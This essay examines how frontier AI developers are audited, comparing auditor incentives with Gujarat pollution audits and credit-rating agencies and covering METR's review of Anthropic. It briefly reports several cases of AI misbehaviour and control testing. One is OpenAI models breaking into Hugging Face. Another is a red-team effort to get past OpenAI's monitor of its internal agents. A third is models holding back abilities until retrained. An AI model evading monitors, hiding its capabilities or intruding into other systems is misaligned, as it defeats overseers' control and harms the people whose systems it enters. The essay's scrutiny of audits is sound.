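If back-checks raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 20%, silence would cost the auditor $4 million on average, compared with $2.5 million for an honest report, so honesty would pay. But if a reputation for leniency also brought in $5 million of business from other developers, silence would be worth $7.5 million, more than its $4 million cost, and back-checks alone would not be enough. Assigning auditors at random removes both gains, because a lenient auditor neither keeps the client nor attracts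 new ones. A developer could still offer its assigned auditor a bribe, but back-checks make a bribe riskier to accept. The fee must also cover the cost of the work, or auditors will skip the work.

AI audits would also be harder to back-check than the Gujarat audits. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same chemicals at the same pipes in the same way, so a large gap between their readings was evidence of a false report. But two honest experts can examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it is aligned. Back-checks would therefore work better on facts, such as whether a developer ran a test before a launch, than on judgments about what the result means.

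### Shopping for a good credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank could show the same bundle to several agencies and pay only the one whose grade it liked.

Shopping of this kind inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky bundle the top grade, and their mistakes are unrelated. A bank that sees all three grades and publishes only the best has a 49% chance of getting a top grade for the bundle. Investors who don't know about the other two grades will be too confident in it.

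The agencies' mistakes weren't all honest, however. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of one agency's ratings of bundled debt. One team at the agency rated new securities, and another monitored them later. The monitoring team, which was further from the sales process, made more accurate judgments, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Another 2011 study, by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

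The US government's commission on the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed, so that figure doesn't measure dishonesty. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which banks would have to pay rating agencies upfront, so that an agency could earn a fee even if the bank chose another agency's grade. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

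AI developers can still choose their auditors, including under the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board America created in 2002 to oversee accountants. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent what the company calls "evaluator shopping". That could be closer to the Gujarat reform than anything in the accord, depending on who assigned the evaluators.

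Hospitals could also pool their money and hire an auditor themselves, as investors sometimes do with rating agencies. The developer would still have to give the auditor access to its systems.

### What an auditor can't learn by asking the model

An auditor with black-box access can send a model requests and read its answers, but can't see how it works inside. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that this leaves too much hidden. The model's answers show only how it responds to the requests the auditor thought to send, which may not include the dangerous ones.

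White-box access (to the model's weights and internal calculations) lets an auditor search for weaknesses more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how changing each part of a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to build a request that defeats the safeguards. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model. If the model fails a dangerous task at first but succeeds after a little training, it probably already had much of the ability and was refusing or holding back.

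Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. A developer's record of a strange result may lead an auditor to a problem that the auditor would never have found by sending requests to the model.

Some auditors have much more access now than when that paper appeared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, test its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning. METR also reviewed non-public evidence about the risk that these agents would deliberately cause harm. It gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but did not control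 what it wrote, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Giving auditors access creates security risks. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Even a developer with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to limit what auditors can take away.

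### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began a closer study of one company, Anthropic, to find out whether it was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

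*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and the dates on which models became available to most of its staff. Those dates matter because staff may use a model for months to help build its successor before customers hear of it. METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

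METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those whose results a computer can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
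| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it couldn't publish | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the findings may not apply to more complex work.

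Even a hospital that never used an unreleased model would be affected if the pace of progress doubled. If yearly audits were frequent enough in 2025, auditors would then need to do one every six months to cover the same amount of progress.

### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

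The public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to two. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

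METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The comparison is strong evidence in favour of this kind of audit. METR found the discrepancy because it could read both versions, and no outsider could have found it from the public report alone. METR had also criticised Anthropic before, when it judged that the company's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other weaknesses, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

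An auditor's criticism is better evidence of its honesty than its praise, because a captured auditor would avoid criticizing the developer. But November's main finding was only partly unwelcome to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding about the August report was stronger evidence that METR would publish something embarrassing.

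The audit was also late. METR's conclusions about the July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. At the new pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

### Evidence that readers couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included important intermediate measurements, forecasts, and estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving.

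METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. But if they set aside METR's overall judgment, they have only the published estimates of acceleration, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the low end would be hardly any acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Not wanting to speed up other laboratories is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since Anthropic had been calling for a slower race. Outsiders can't tell how far each reason influenced a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing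 it. A year earlier, however, METR (2025) had found the redactions in another Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In the four-company pilot, METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, none were important to its conclusions.

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explained why such gaps matter. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Outsiders would then only have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, not that it had made the right call on every difficult question. Cotra wrote of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine", which was not true of the November assessment.

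Published evidence also exposes weak or overly friendly evaluators, much as back-checks exposed false readings in Gujarat. When a developer has good reason to keep the evidence secret, someone else with access could check the evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving company boards, and in some cases regulators, the full audit and the public a redacted version. A second evaluator could go further and repeat a random part of the first one's work.

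Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and also some of what it examined, whereas plants in Gujarat couldn't tell auditors which pipes to leave out. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on this. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason for the change, which may have been innocent, but the check would have produced the kind of evidence that sceptics ask for.

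### Outside reviews at OpenAI and Google

METR also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, trying to get past the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this. A hospital therefore has better evidence that the vulnerabilities existed than that they have been fixed.

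METR's home page lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, but none at Google or Meta. Google and Meta did take part in the four-company pilot, which gives outsiders some independent evidence about them. xAI and the Chinese laboratories did not take part.

These differences make it risky to compare developers by the number of faults auditors have found. METR was able to report that Anthropic had understated its progress because Anthropic had shown METR the private version of its report. Google may have described its own progress more accurately than Anthropic did, or less accurately, and a hospital has no comparable study to judge by. Buyers who punish the developer with the most published criticism would discourage other developers from letting auditors in.

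### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Krywko reports that they would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he supported the idea.

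METR's team had started to receive such access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so a hospital might reasonably ask how the two companies have kept that business separate from the evaluation.

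Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, calls Amodei's understanding of the task "extremely naive". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents are useless to someone who doesn't know what to look for. METR's study partly supports him, since interviews with researchers helped METR interpret the numbers. Continuing access would make such conversations easier.

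But Chiodo also fears that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Their record gives some support to the objection. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that staff had often deferred to the banks they oversaw. Bank supervisors also have legal powers that METR lacks.

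Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the November study, one member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

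In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly as soon as their incentives changed, so professional ties to clients evidently didn't make truthful reporting impossible. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, which left little time to form friendships with the staff.

METR avoids one of the conflicts found in Gujarat because it relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. But it depends on developers for access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Losing access to the leading developers would defeat much of an evaluator's purpose, so this pressure may be nearly as strong as the fear of losing a fee.

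The two critics also object to Anthropic's right, under Amodei's proposal, to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Chiodo says that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

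So far, the November reports fit both accounts. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that its August report had understated the acceleration, as Amodei's rule requires. It also withheld most of the best evidence for METR's conclusions about the current pace. A developer could follow the rule exactly and still withhold so much evidence that readers dismissed an unfavourable finding. The rule would be more convincing if an outsider, such as a regulator, could review disputed redactions and overrule the company.

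### Not enough people to do the work

Chiodo believes an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because it can't properly audit a role that none of its members understands. METR's team at Anthropic fell far short of that. Repeating METR's study at all nine developers in the AI Safety Index would take about 23 people eleven weeks, and would answer only one question about each company.

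Developers compete with auditors for the same experts. Anthropic, for example, made an offer to a member of METR's team. Stricter independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. A cooling-off period would exclude some of the people who best understand how a frontier developer works, and a ban on close social ties would exclude more, because many people in this small field know each other.

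In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed when the fee covered the real cost of an audit, but those firms already had certified staff and an established method. AI auditing is short of both. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers, and suggest that small organisations combine their expertise or subcontract parts of an audit. They also want auditors to automate their procedures where possible, which would give the few experts more time for interviews and difficult judgments.

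The White House accord may strain the supply of auditors further, because all six signatories have agreed to appoint one by 31 December. Some signatories may settle for whoever is available. In Gujarat, when auditors charged too little to cover the measurements, it was a good sign that they weren't taking them. A hospital can look for similar signs by asking how many people worked on its AI supplier's audit, for how long, and who paid them.
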